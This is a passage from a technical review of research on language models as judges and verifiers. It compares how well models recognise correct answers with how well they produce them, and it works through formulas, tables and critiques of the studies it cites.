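| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Every model scored within two points of this figure except GPT 5.4 nano, which did worse. On average, these models showed no sign of recognising more facts than they could state. The same arithmetic explains why the raw difference between U_V and U_G was larger in smaller models, which Davidson and colleagues report as a widening gap. Smaller models can state fewer facts, so more of their verification score comes from guessing.

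There may be a real gap in the middle regime that the averages don't show, if the models did worse than chance elsewhere, as GPT 5.4 nano did overall. The wrong answers were also hard to reject, so recognising the right answer for these facts takes almost as much precision as stating it. A model that remembers roughly where the share index stood in a given month could dismiss a value that was 30% too high, but not one that was 1% too high.

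Some verdicts were guesses based on the prompt rather than on knowledge of the event. Asked about a lottery draw from 2002, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned in one response that statements in prompts like this one usually match the record, and accepted the numbers. In another, it reasoned that such specific numbers were probably a made-up test. No model declined to give a verdict, although several declined to state facts they were unlikely to know. A judge's willingness to grade is therefore not evidence that it knows the subject.

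Davidson and colleagues also looked for the multi-verse state using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They asked models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week, when it had actually held that rank a few weeks earlier or later. Models wrongly accepted these songs more often than random songs from the same week's top ten. The effect was strongest when the song was one week off and had mostly faded at five weeks.

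### Filtering a model's own answers

An earlier and widely cited measurement of the gap comes from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*. They were interested in whether a model can improve by learning from its own best answers, so they measured how well it picks them out. The model answers each question 128 times, then checks every answer, and a filter discards those with low marks. The gap is the accuracy of the answers that remain minus the accuracy of all the answers:

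gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

Here f is the model that answers, g is the model that checks, and J is the share of correct answers. Usually f and g are the same model. If 64 of the 128 answers to a question are correct, the accuracy is 50%. If the filter keeps 50 answers and 30 of them are correct, the accuracy rises to 60% and the gap is 10 points. The relative gap divides this gain by the room for improvement, which gives 10 / 50, or 20%. Song and colleagues calculate this relative gap for each question and then average the results.

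A positive gap under this definition means only that the filter keeps a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones, not that the model checks answers better than it produces them. This condition is easy to meet, so a model's failure to meet it is more informative than its success.

Song and colleagues tried several ways of having a model check answers. In one, the model gives a direct verdict, and the mark is the probability it assigns to the word "Correct". In another, it reasons in writing and then gives a mark from 1 to 10. The table shows results for the Qwen 2 models, which used written reasoning to check mathematics and Sudoku, and direct verdicts for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. The relative gap is a percentage, and the other results are in percentage points.

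| Qwen 2 model | Mathematics: accuracy | Gap | Relative gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Gap | Natural Questions: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 6.5 | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 48.8 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 76.4 | 2.0 | 13.7 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 29.1 | 0.8 |
| 72B | 81.7 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 | 41.5 | 0.3 |

On school mathematics problems, the relative gap grew with model size, but the absolute gap did not. Larger models make fewer mistakes, but they can filter out a larger share of them. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's main training. Each tenfold increase in compute would then add about the same number of points to the relative gap.

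This trend depends on the method of checking. With direct verdicts, the relative gap at one threshold was 15.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 and −15.5% for the 14-billion-parameter version. The trend also disappeared in the chat versions of Qwen 1.5 and the instruction-trained versions of Qwen 2.5, although it held for the three Llama 2 chat models. Most judges are chat or instruction-trained models, so developers can't rely on the trend when choosing one.

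Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves, because their gaps were zero or negative under nearly every method. Their figures support this clearly for Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but less clearly for their other two examples, Qwen 2 0.5B and Llama 2 7B. Both had slightly positive gaps when they reasoned in writing, and gaps of 2 to 5 points under some forms of direct verdict.

Sudoku shows more plainly that checking takes some ability, even when it is easy in principle. The 288 puzzles had only four rows and four columns, and a checker only has to look for repeated numbers. But of the Qwen 2 models, only the largest gained anything from checking. Its accuracy rose from 8.8% to about 26%. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models had seen worked checks of mathematics in training but few of Sudoku.

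They also varied the checker while keeping the answers fixed, and larger checkers produced larger gaps. This supports the idea that more capable models judge better, though larger models differ from smaller ones in much more than knowledge. Getting better at solving problems may not be enough to make a model a better judge. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training models to solve problems did not improve their checking by as much.

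### Why Natural Questions showed no gap

On Natural Questions, no Qwen 2 model gained even one point from checking its own answers, and several other models lost accuracy. Song and colleagues had expected this because they think a model can answer a factual question only if it has learned the fact, and that checking can't help if it hasn't.

Davidson and colleagues offer a different explanation. The questions in Natural Questions are about well-known facts that appear many times in training data. These facts would be in the third regime, where the gap has closed because models have become as good at generating answers as at verifying them.

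The scores don't fit this explanation well. Qwen 2 72B answered only 41.5% of the questions correctly, so it was far from able to produce every answer. The explanation could still work if the model had learned some of the facts thoroughly and the others hardly at all. But Calderon and colleagues found many facts between those extremes. In the Gemma 3 models they tested, up to 40% of the facts were stored but out of reach without extended reasoning. A gap should appear for facts like these.

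The way Song and colleagues measured the gap may explain more. Their filter chooses among the model's own answers to one question, so it can help only if some of those answers are right and others wrong. In *Inside-Out*, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered about 1,700 factual questions 1,000 times each, and on 56% of the questions all 1,000 answers were wrong. A small classifier that used the models' internal activity then chose one answer to each question, which raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the lists that lacked it, accuracy rose to 32.0%. The models therefore contained the information needed to recognise many right answers that they had not produced in 1,000 attempts.

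A prompted judge can't read its own internal activity as the classifier did. However, *Inside-Out* also tested a method closer to judging, which asks the model whether an answer is true and scores the answer by the probability the model gives to "True". For every model and type of question, this score ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the model's probability of producing each answer did.

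A second disadvantage of filtering as a test of recognition is that the wrong answers are the model's own mistakes, which it already finds plausible. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them complete it. On three sets of factual questions, including Natural Questions, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Part of the improvement came from the hint itself, since a model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without knowing the fact.

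Sok and colleagues tested models on questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely choices. To separate recognition from guessing, they compared that token with a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and that the model gave about the same probability. Four models continued the correct token more confidently in 60–67% of cases, where chance would be 50%, so they recognised some answers they would not have produced, though not reliably. Llama 3.1 8B gained little when it searched for the correct token without help, because it was usually more confident in its own wrong token.

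The two findings are therefore compatible. A model may recognise that Canberra is a better answer than a random city, yet still prefer Sydney if that is the answer it would have given. Davidson and colleagues found a gap when they supplied both right and wrong answers from outside, while Song and colleagues found none using only answers the model itself produced. The use of direct verdicts may also have contributed to the difference, since extended reasoning can help a model recall facts it misses at first. A judge usually grades another model's answers, so its task is closer to the one Davidson and colleagues tested, except when the other model makes the same mistakes as the judge.

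### How much knowledge recognition takes

Recognising a fact takes some knowledge of it, but less than stating it does. The invented facts are the best evidence for both points. Models could verify these facts better than chance only after they had started training on them, but they could do this before they could state them. Models had seen too little of the lottery numbers from the early 2000s to recognise or state them.

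Longer reasoning can make up for weak recall, but it is a poor substitute for a missing fact. Calderon and colleagues found that the models designed for extended reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not otherwise recall, and at most a fifth of those they had not stored. Davidson and colleagues found no such benefit when they raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, and its ability to state facts did not change. It accepted more right answers (TPR rose from 0.82 to 0.90) but rejected slightly fewer wrong ones (TNR fell from 0.64 to 0.61), so it mostly became readier to accept answers. However, Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, and a little reasoning may be enough to recover most of what a model can recover. Reasoning about related facts may also help less with recalling exact scores and lottery numbers than with recalling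 the name of a band.

Recognising a right answer takes less knowledge than producing one, but how much less depends on the wrong answers. A vague memory is enough to reject an absurd answer, but a judge needs a precise one to reject an index value that is 1% off, last week's number-one song or a mistake it often makes itself. In *No Free Labels*, four of the five judges did better than chance on pairs from questions they had failed, so they could recognise some right answers they had not produced.

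## The view that judging is a skill apart from knowing

Someone who can solve every problem on an exam may still mark other people's answers badly, by skimming the working or trusting a neat layout. If language models are like this, a model's knowledge is a poor guide to how well it judges, and developers should test and train judging directly.

On this view, a model's ability to answer a question should be only weakly related to whether it judges answers to that question correctly. Two models that solve the same number of problems could differ widely as judges, and practice at judging should improve a model's verdicts more than practice at solving. *Do Before You Judge*, by Lin and colleagues, tested the first prediction, and studies of trained judges provide evidence on the other two.

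### Eleven judges on 21 tasks

Lin and colleagues took 100 questions from each of 21 tasks. Fourteen were subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, three were sets of school mathematics problems, and four were sets of conversations. Ministral 8B and two Llama 3.1 models wrote the candidate answers. Eleven judges, from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.1 405B, answered the same questions and separately decided whether each candidate answer was correct. The judges saw no reference answer, but for the exam and mathematics questions the judging prompt included an instruction to solve the question first.

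The first results seem to support the view that a model can grade only what it can answer. On MMLU-Pro, the judges had F1 scores of 86–91% on questions they had solved and 33–55% on those they had failed. Across all the tasks, only Gemini 2.0 Flash judged better on questions it had failed, and only on one of the mathematics sets.

Lin and colleagues then split the verdicts by whether the candidate answer was right. Judges generally did well on right answers, even to questions they had failed, and much worse on wrong ones. Much of this gap comes from leniency. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers each judge accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 rejected only about 60% of wrong answers to questions they had solved themselves.

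To measure the link between solving and judging with the candidate's correctness held fixed, Lin and colleagues recorded three yes/no variables for each verdict:

- G = 1 if the judge answers the question correctly itself
- J = 1 if its verdict on the candidate answer is right
- A = 1 if the candidate answer is correct

They then calculated the partial correlation between G and J:

r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²)]

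The formula takes the correlation between solving and judging, subtracts the part due to their shared link with the candidate's correctness, and rescales the result for the variation that remains. If solving and judging correlate at 0.40, and the candidate's correctness correlates at 0.40 with solving and at 0.50 with judging, the partial correlation is (0.40 − 0.20) / √(0.84 × 0.75), or 0.25.

The table shows results for the three tasks that Lin and colleagues chose as representative, with 11 judges on each. The last two columns show the results when each judge used its own answer as its reference.

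| Task | Partial correlations | Number below 0.3 | With own answer as reference | Number above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.13 to 0.29 | 11 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.06 to 0.38 | 7 | 0.26 to 0.69 | 3 |
| MT-Bench Writing | 0.12 to 0.46 | 7 | 0.42 to 0.93 | 10 |

With ordinary prompting, 25 of the 33 correlations fell below 0.3 and none exceeded 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

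Two of the three tasks provide weaker evidence. The stronger judges solved nearly all of the GSM8K problems, leaving very few failures for comparison. Lin and colleagues excluded this task from part of their analysis for that reason, yet it supplies a third of the correlations. In MT-Bench Writing, a model answers by picking which of two pieces of writing people preferred, and the judge then decides whether another model picked correctly. Both abilities are forms of judging, so the correlation between them is weak evidence about knowledge.

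MMLU-Pro is the best test, because its questions have factual answers and the judges failed many of them. Each correlation on it is based on 4,200 verdicts, so even the lowest, 0.13, is unlikely to be due to chance. Solving and judging are linked on these questions, and the dispute is over how strong the link is.

### The mix of right and wrong answers

The gap in F1 is poor evidence that solving a question helps a judge to grade it, because F1 rises with the share of answers that are correct. If that share is p, a judge that accepts every answer has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 91% on the questions it solved and 35% on those it failed. A judge that accepts every answer would get the same scores if 83% of the answers were correct in the first group and 21% in the second.

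The next table compares this judge with two that have some skill. Each judge's TPR and TNR stay fixed, and only the share of correct answers changes.

| Judge | F1, 80% correct | F1, 30% correct | Kappa, 80% correct | Kappa, 30% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lenient (TPR 0.95, TNR 0.40) | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Even-handed (TPR 0.80, TNR 0.80) | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

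F1 falls for all three judges, although none of them has become worse at judging.

A judge that accepts everything has a kappa of 0 whatever the mix, so this artefact can't explain the drop in kappa that *No Free Labels* found on failed questions. A lenient judge's kappa does fall somewhat, which could explain part of the drop in single grading, but not in pairwise grading, where the mix is always even.

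### How weak the link is

A correlation of 0.28 sounds weak because correlations can in principle reach 1. Two yes/no variables can reach 1 only if they have the same success rate. Suppose a judge solves 70 of 100 questions and gives the right verdict on 85. Even if all 15 wrong verdicts concern questions it failed, it must also have judged 15 failed questions correctly. The highest possible correlation is

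√[(0.70 × 0.15) / (0.85 × 0.30)] = 0.64

The ceiling on the correlation can be even lower when the candidate answer's correctness is held fixed. If a judge solves 85% of the questions whose candidate answers are correct and accepts 95% of those answers, the correlation between solving a question and accepting its answer can't exceed 0.55 within that group.

For the judge that solves 70% of the questions and gives the right verdict on 85%, a correlation of 0.28 means that about 92% of its verdicts are right on the questions it solved and about 70% on those it failed. Its error rate is more than three times as high on the failed questions. Lin and colleagues' results on MMLU-Pro are therefore compatible with a difference that matters a good deal in practice.

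The link between knowing and judging well is still much weaker than it would be if judges solved each question and compared answers. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models this process mathematically for questions with a single right answer, where the judge has no rubric or outside evidence. It assumes that the judge forms its own answer without being influenced by the candidate's, and that when the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. The judge's verdict depends on whether the two answers agree.

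Suppose such a judge solves 70% of a set of ten-option questions, and half of the candidate answers are correct. On the questions it solves, all its verdicts are right. On the questions it fails, it rejects every correct answer. It also rejects eight in nine wrong answers and accepts the rest because they match its own wrong choice, so 44% of its verdicts on those questions are right. The partial correlation would be about 0.7, or a little lower if the judge and the other model tend to fail on the same questions. The judges that Lin and colleagues tested reached at most 0.29 on MMLU-Pro.

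The judge in this example would accept only 37% of the answers when 50% are correct, but the real judges accepted too many, probably because the candidate answer influenced them. It may therefore matter whether a judge commits to its own answer before seeing the candidate's.

In these results, whether a judge answers a question correctly affects its verdict but doesn't determine it. A judge can fail a question and still grade an answer to it correctly, or solve the question and accept a wrong answer.

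Lin and colleagues also advise against assuming that the top model on a question-answering benchmark will be a reliable judge. Their partial correlations can't test that advice, because each one compares different questions for the same judge. Across the 11 judges, those that solved more questions generally had higher F1 scores, most clearly on the exam and mathematics questions. A strong solver could therefore be a sensible first choice of judge, even though its success on a particular question is a weak guide to its verdict on that question.

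### The judge's own answer as a reference

Lin and colleagues tested a simple way to bring the two abilities closer together. The judge first answers the question itself, then judges with that answer in its prompt as the reference. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 exceeded 0.5.

Judges became much better at rejecting wrong answers to questions they had solved. On MMLU-Pro, they scored 78–97% on these answers, mostly above 90%. This suggests that, under the ordinary prompt, the strong judges had the knowledge they needed but did not apply it reliably.

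However, the rise in correlation is not in itself an improvement, because the method partly creates the link it measures. When a judge relies on its own answer, the accuracy of its judgment will tend to follow the accuracy of that answer. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved F1 only for judges that solved more than half of the questions themselves. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ between tasks, and they warn that a judge with a wrong reference may reject correct answers. *No Free Labels* found a similar pattern in pairwise grading.

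The method is therefore most useful to a developer who has a strong solver but no answer key. It makes solving ability a better predictor of judging ability, but only by making the judge's verdicts depend on what the judge can solve.

### Writing, choosing and finding mistakes

The idea that models can produce good work without being able to assess it goes back at least to *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023). The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. The models first wrote responses, which crowd workers checked, and then tried to pick the correct response from a list. People did both tasks for comparison. At least one model beat people at writing but did worse than them at choosing on 10 of the 13 sets, and both models did so on seven.

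GPT-4's ability to pick the right option depended heavily on what the wrong options were. On a summary task, it always picked the right summary when the others were far off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People were accurate in both cases. The researchers also asked models questions about text the models had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

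These results show that models and people have a different balance of abilities. They don't show that models choose worse than they write. The two scores also aren't directly comparable, because any acceptable response counted as a success in writing, while choosing required the one marked correct. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gives a more direct example, in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then misjudged the same answer. The models in both papers are now several generations old.

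A judge must do more to find the first mistake in a worked solution than to accept or reject the result. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 800 problems, half from GSM8K and half from MATH, a harder collection. Each problem came with a step-by-step solution in which human annotators had marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The models tried to solve each problem and, in a separate task, either identified the first wrong step in the given solution or judged the solution correct. The table gives the percentage of correct responses, averaged or pooled over three runs.

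| Model and problem set | Problems solved | Assessment, solved problems | Assessment, failed problems | Assessment, sound solutions | Assessment, faulty solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 94.9 | 48.6 | 6.6 | 91.2 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5, GSM8K | 97.4 | 50.2 | 16.1 | 97.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4, MATH | 29.8 | 61.5 | 23.0 | 72.9 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5, MATH | 30.5 | 70.5 | 24.6 | 87.4 | 7.4 |

The models were 34 to 46 points better at assessing solutions to problems they had solved. But even on GSM8K, where they solved nearly every problem, they located the first mistake in only about 5% of faulty solutions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that being able to solve a problem helps a model assess solutions to it, but that assessment also requires following someone else's steps and identifying where they go wrong.

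Several problems make these figures unreliable. One is that the answer key numbers the steps from 0, while the models may have counted from 1. For example, one solution wrongly claims that sine is positive in the fourth quadrant, and the key places this first mistake at step 2. GPT-4 described the same mistake but placed it at step 3, so its response counted as wrong. If the same mismatch affected many items, it would explain much of the 5–10% accuracy on faulty solutions.

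GPT-5's 30.5% on MATH is also implausibly low. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, a version of the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B scored 75% on 500 problems from the same collection. Automatic marking may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. If so, GPT-5 solved many of the problems it was marked as failing, and the split between solved and failed problems is wrong.

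The comparison also doesn't hold the soundness of the solutions fixed, a weakness it shares with the one based on F1. GPT-5's scores of 70.5% and 24.6% could arise even if solving a problem made no difference to assessing it. Given its accuracy on sound and faulty solutions, this would happen if about 79% of the solutions were sound on the MATH problems it solved and about 22% on those it failed.

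Individual cases still show that a model can succeed at solving a problem and fail at judging a solution to it, or the reverse. On one GSM8K problem, GPT-4 got the right answer but blamed step 5 of a faulty solution, where it had found a real counting error. The annotators had marked step 2, and a difference of one in the numbering can't explain a gap of three steps. On another problem, GPT-4 failed to work out how long someone spent on meditation and yoga in four weeks, but correctly accepted a solution that reached 34 hours. The second case is weaker evidence of skill at judging, since a model that accepted every solution would have done the same.

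General ability may predict judging skill even less well when the judge assesses something other than correctness. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared models' scores on standard benchmarks with how well they judged whether responses were safe. No benchmark consistently predicted safety judging across three datasets, and neither did a model's own behaviour. For example, gpt-oss-20b was very safe itself but judged safety badly on one dataset, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the reverse on another. Judging safety requires knowing what people consider unsafe, which tests of academic knowledge don't measure.

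### Training models to judge

The best test of whether judging is a separate skill is to train two copies of the same model, one to solve problems and one to judge answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* did this with three small Qwen 2.5 models and a set of mathematics problems. One copy earned a reward for each correct solution, and the other for each correct verdict on its own solutions, with each batch split evenly between right and wrong ones. Both trained for 1,000 steps. The researchers then tested solving on six mathematics benchmarks and judging on another model's solutions.

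| Model | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The two copies of the smallest model solved about the same number of problems, but the one trained to judge was 16 points better at judging. The gap in judging was about 10 points for the 3B model, and training that model to solve made its judging worse. These results show that judging can improve without a matching improvement in solving, which is hard to explain if a model can grade only problems it can solve.

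For the 7B model, however, the difference was less than one point. The paper tests no larger models, so it is unclear whether strong solvers benefit from this training. The judging scores are also raw accuracy, which depends on the mix of right and wrong solutions.

Training to judge also made the models better at solving, about as much as training to solve did, so the two skills are not wholly separate. This may be because a model that can spot mistakes also catches its own while solving. When the researchers inserted mistakes into partly finished solutions, the 7B copy trained to judge recovered from them more often than the copy trained to solve. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a related result: training a solver to use a verifier's feedback raised its success on hard problems from 36.7% to 47.7%, even before it received any feedback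 on its answers. The verifier had learned from correct solutions, so some outside knowledge entered the process.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well judge training carries over to new questions. They paired right and wrong answers from the same model, as JudgeBench does, and GPT-4o wrote several judgments of each pair. The judges learned to imitate the judgments that reached the right verdict and to prefer them to the ones that didn't. At test time, a judge scored on a pair only if it picked the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

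The table shows results for judges trained and tested on answers from the stronger group of models. "Seen" questions appeared in training, but with different answers.

| Judge | Mathematics: untrained, new questions | Trained, new questions | Trained, seen questions | MMLU-Pro: untrained, new questions | Trained, new questions | Trained, seen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8 | 59.3 | 65.2 | – | – | – |
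| Ministral 8B | 29.1 | 60.9 | 67.3 | 25.7 | 47.1 | 50.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.0 | 71.1 | 81.3 | 36.3 | 57.3 | 61.8 |

Training raised every judge's accuracy on new mathematics questions by more than 30 points, so most of what the judges learned applied beyond the training questions. Some of the gain may come from consistency, because a judge that guessed but kept its choice when the order of the answers changed would score 50%. But the trained judges scored well above 50% in mathematics. They may also have become better at solving problems, as the Qwen models did.

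Mistral 24B gained another ten points in mathematics when it had already seen the question. The answers in the test were new, so it couldn't have memorised the verdicts. It had probably learned something about the correct answers to those questions, which is knowledge rather than judging skill. The gains were smaller on MMLU-Pro, whose questions depend more on knowledge, according to Singh and colleagues. This may be because practice at judging can't supply many missing facts, but the MMLU-Pro judges also had only a seventh as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

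The skill was also partly specific to the answers used in training. After training on answers from weaker models, Mistral 24B scored 71.4% on such answers but 65.2% on stronger models' answers to the same questions. Training on the stronger models' answers raised its score on them to 71.1%. Developers who train a judge may therefore need to retrain it as the models it grades improve.

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) avoid using new labels by building pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how a model produced it. For example, they assume that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt. They use these pairs to update a reward model while it trains another model to answer questions. The trained model ended up stronger than one trained with a fixed reward model, and it kept improving for at least ten rounds.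 This is only indirect evidence of better judging, because the comparison measures the quality of the trained model's answers, not the accuracy of the reward model's scores.

Models trained to judge aren't always better at it than general models. *JudgePanel* compared both kinds on four benchmarks and found no consistent advantage for specialised judges, even those with 70 billion parameters. Judges trained only by trial and reward did worse than similar-sized ones that had first learned from good examples. Small general models can also judge well. In *SLMJury* (2026), models with no judge training agreed with the correct verdicts almost 90% of the time across eight benchmarks, and the best 4-billion-parameter judges were within two points of the best 14-billion-parameter one. These are raw agreement figures, which may overstate how well a lenient judge performs, but they give little sign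 that knowing less held the smaller models back.

Training a model to judge can improve its consistency, which is distinct from knowledge of the subject. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges kept the same preference when two answers were swapped, and whether their preferences formed a coherent ranking. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Most judges with specialised training were more consistent than the models they were built from. Across 13 models, those with more consistent preferences also tended to score better on benchmarks with known answers, although a judge can be consistently wrong.

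Feng and colleagues also had judges write their own criteria for a question before comparing answers. Swapping the order of the answers then reversed the judges' verdicts 16% less often, although writing criteria gave them no new facts. The researchers suggest that without this step, judges apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question.

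## How question difficulty and the answerer's strength change what knowledge buys

How much a judge gains from being a good solver depends on the difficulty of the question and the strength of the answerer (the model whose answer the judge grades). Zhou and colleagues measured both effects by having 15 models answer the same questions and check one another's answers, which let them vary question difficulty, answerer strength and the judge's own solving ability.

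### How the study measured difficulty

GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters worked on 12 benchmarks. These contained 2,347 math problems, from school arithmetic to competition level; 1,196 college-level exam questions from MMLU-Pro; and 901 questions on logic, reading and graduate-level science, which the study groups as natural-language reasoning.

The 15 models answered each question 64 times. A question's difficulty score, d(x), is the share of those answers that were correct, so a high score means an easy question. A question answered correctly 45% of the time has a d(x) of 0.45, which counts as medium difficulty.

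Every model then acted as a verifier, grading eight answers to each question from each of the 15 models. Where possible, half of the eight answers were right and half were wrong.

The difficulty score needs an answer key, which developers who rely on judges often lack. Zhou and colleagues therefore also estimated difficulty without one, by measuring how much eight answers from Qwen 2.5 3B disagreed, from 0 if all eight were the same to 1 if all were different. The findings about difficulty held with this score too.

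### Easier questions help verifiers accept right answers

In all three areas, TPR rose steadily from the hardest quarter of questions to the easiest, while TNR showed no clear trend. If verifiers had only become more lenient on easier questions, accepting more correct and incorrect answers alike, TNR would have fallen there too. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, describes this kind of leniency in a model that checked software fixes.

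Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that verifiers often solve the question themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five balls, each ball a different colour. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The bags end up the same if Bob returns either of the two balls that share a colour, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen 2.5 3B got this right, but GPT-4o, as the verifier, got 1/5 and rejected the correct answer.

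To see how common this was, another model read a large sample of GPT-4o's explanations and looked for mistakes in GPT-4o's own solutions. It found one in 39.1% of the wrong rejections on hard questions, and in a smaller share on easier questions. This doesn't prove that the mistakes caused the rejections, because an explanation that rejects a right answer will often contain a false claim. Most of the wrong rejections also remain unexplained, because the model found no such mistake in them.

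Some may come from a different reading of the task. One question asks whether "platypuses are reptiles" can be inferred from statements that include "platypuses are mammals". The official answer is "uncertain", presumably because none of the statements rules out being both. Qwen 2.5 72B judged the answer to be "no" and rejected a correct response, which doesn't suggest that it lacked knowledge about platypuses.

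Solving the question and comparing answers can even make a verifier worse than a coin toss, as happened on hard reasoning questions with few options. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every right answer, so its TPR is 0. It rejects a wrong answer only if that answer differs from its own wrong choice, which happens half the time, so its TNR is 0.5 and its balanced accuracy is 0.25. With more possible answers, two wrong ones match less often, so balanced accuracy gets closer to 0.5.

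### Stronger answerers make errors that are harder to catch

When Qwen 2.5 72B checked mathematics answers, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. In all three areas, nearly every verifier rejected a smaller share of wrong answers (TNR) as the answerer got stronger. The share of correct answers accepted (TPR) was mostly above 70% and rose slightly with stronger answerers. Question difficulty can't explain the fall in TNR, because the comparison used only questions that every model had answered wrongly at least once.

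Stronger models made fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, slipping in basic arithmetic or never reaching a final answer. In one problem, two people each pick one of the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick odd primes, so the probability is 1/36 + 25/36, or 13/18. Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly, but then added the probability of an odd sum and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen 2.5 72B caught the contradiction and gave the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, but every later step was consistent with that mistake, and it answered 25/36. Qwen 2.5 72B accepted this answer, although it had solved the same problem correctly when checking Llama's.

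Errors in the answer keys may account for part of the fall in TNR. A strong model gives few wrong answers, so right answers marked wrong because of a key error would make up a larger share of all the answers marked wrong. Zhou and colleagues rechecked the marking of mathematics answers with other programs and two language models, but this would catch misread answers rather than errors in the key.

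The same pattern appears with checkers that aren't language models. Iyengar collected 17 models' programs that had failed a thorough set of tests and measured what share passed a less thorough set. The share rose from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and ranking the models by this share gave almost the same order as ranking them by ability (a correlation of 0.97). Tests only check what a program does when it runs, so polished wording can't explain this result.

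For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B passed a fixed cut-off score more often than wrong answers from the 8B version. When Iyengar set a separate cut-off for each answerer, so that 90% of its right answers passed, the difference remained for only 9 of the 19. The reward models had scored the stronger model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong. Some of the fall in TNR that Zhou and colleagues found may likewise come from verifiers accepting more of a strong model's answers, right or wrong, but the same check can't be run on a verifier that returns only "correct" or "incorrect", because it has no cut-off to adjust.

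Unfamiliar answers can also be harder to judge. All the judges that Singh and colleagues trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers, but most of those trained on stronger models' answers also did worse on weaker models' answers, though by less. If stronger models' errors were harder in every respect, judges trained on them should have done better on the weaker models' answers.

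### What a verifier adds by filtering answers

Suppose a fraction p of a model's answers is correct. If a verifier discards the answers it rejects, the fraction of the remaining answers that is correct is

TPR × p / [TPR × p + (1 − TNR) × (1 − p)]

The table applies this to 100 answers from a weaker and a stronger answerer. The TNRs are those of Qwen 2.5 72B, and the TPRs and starting accuracies are assumed.

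| | Weaker answerer | Stronger answerer |
|---|---|---|
| TPR and TNR | 0.90 and 0.68 | 0.95 and 0.17 |
| Correct before filtering | 50% | 80% |
| Right answers kept | 45 of 50 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong answers kept | 16 of 50 | 16.6 of 20 |
| Correct after filtering | 74% | 82% |

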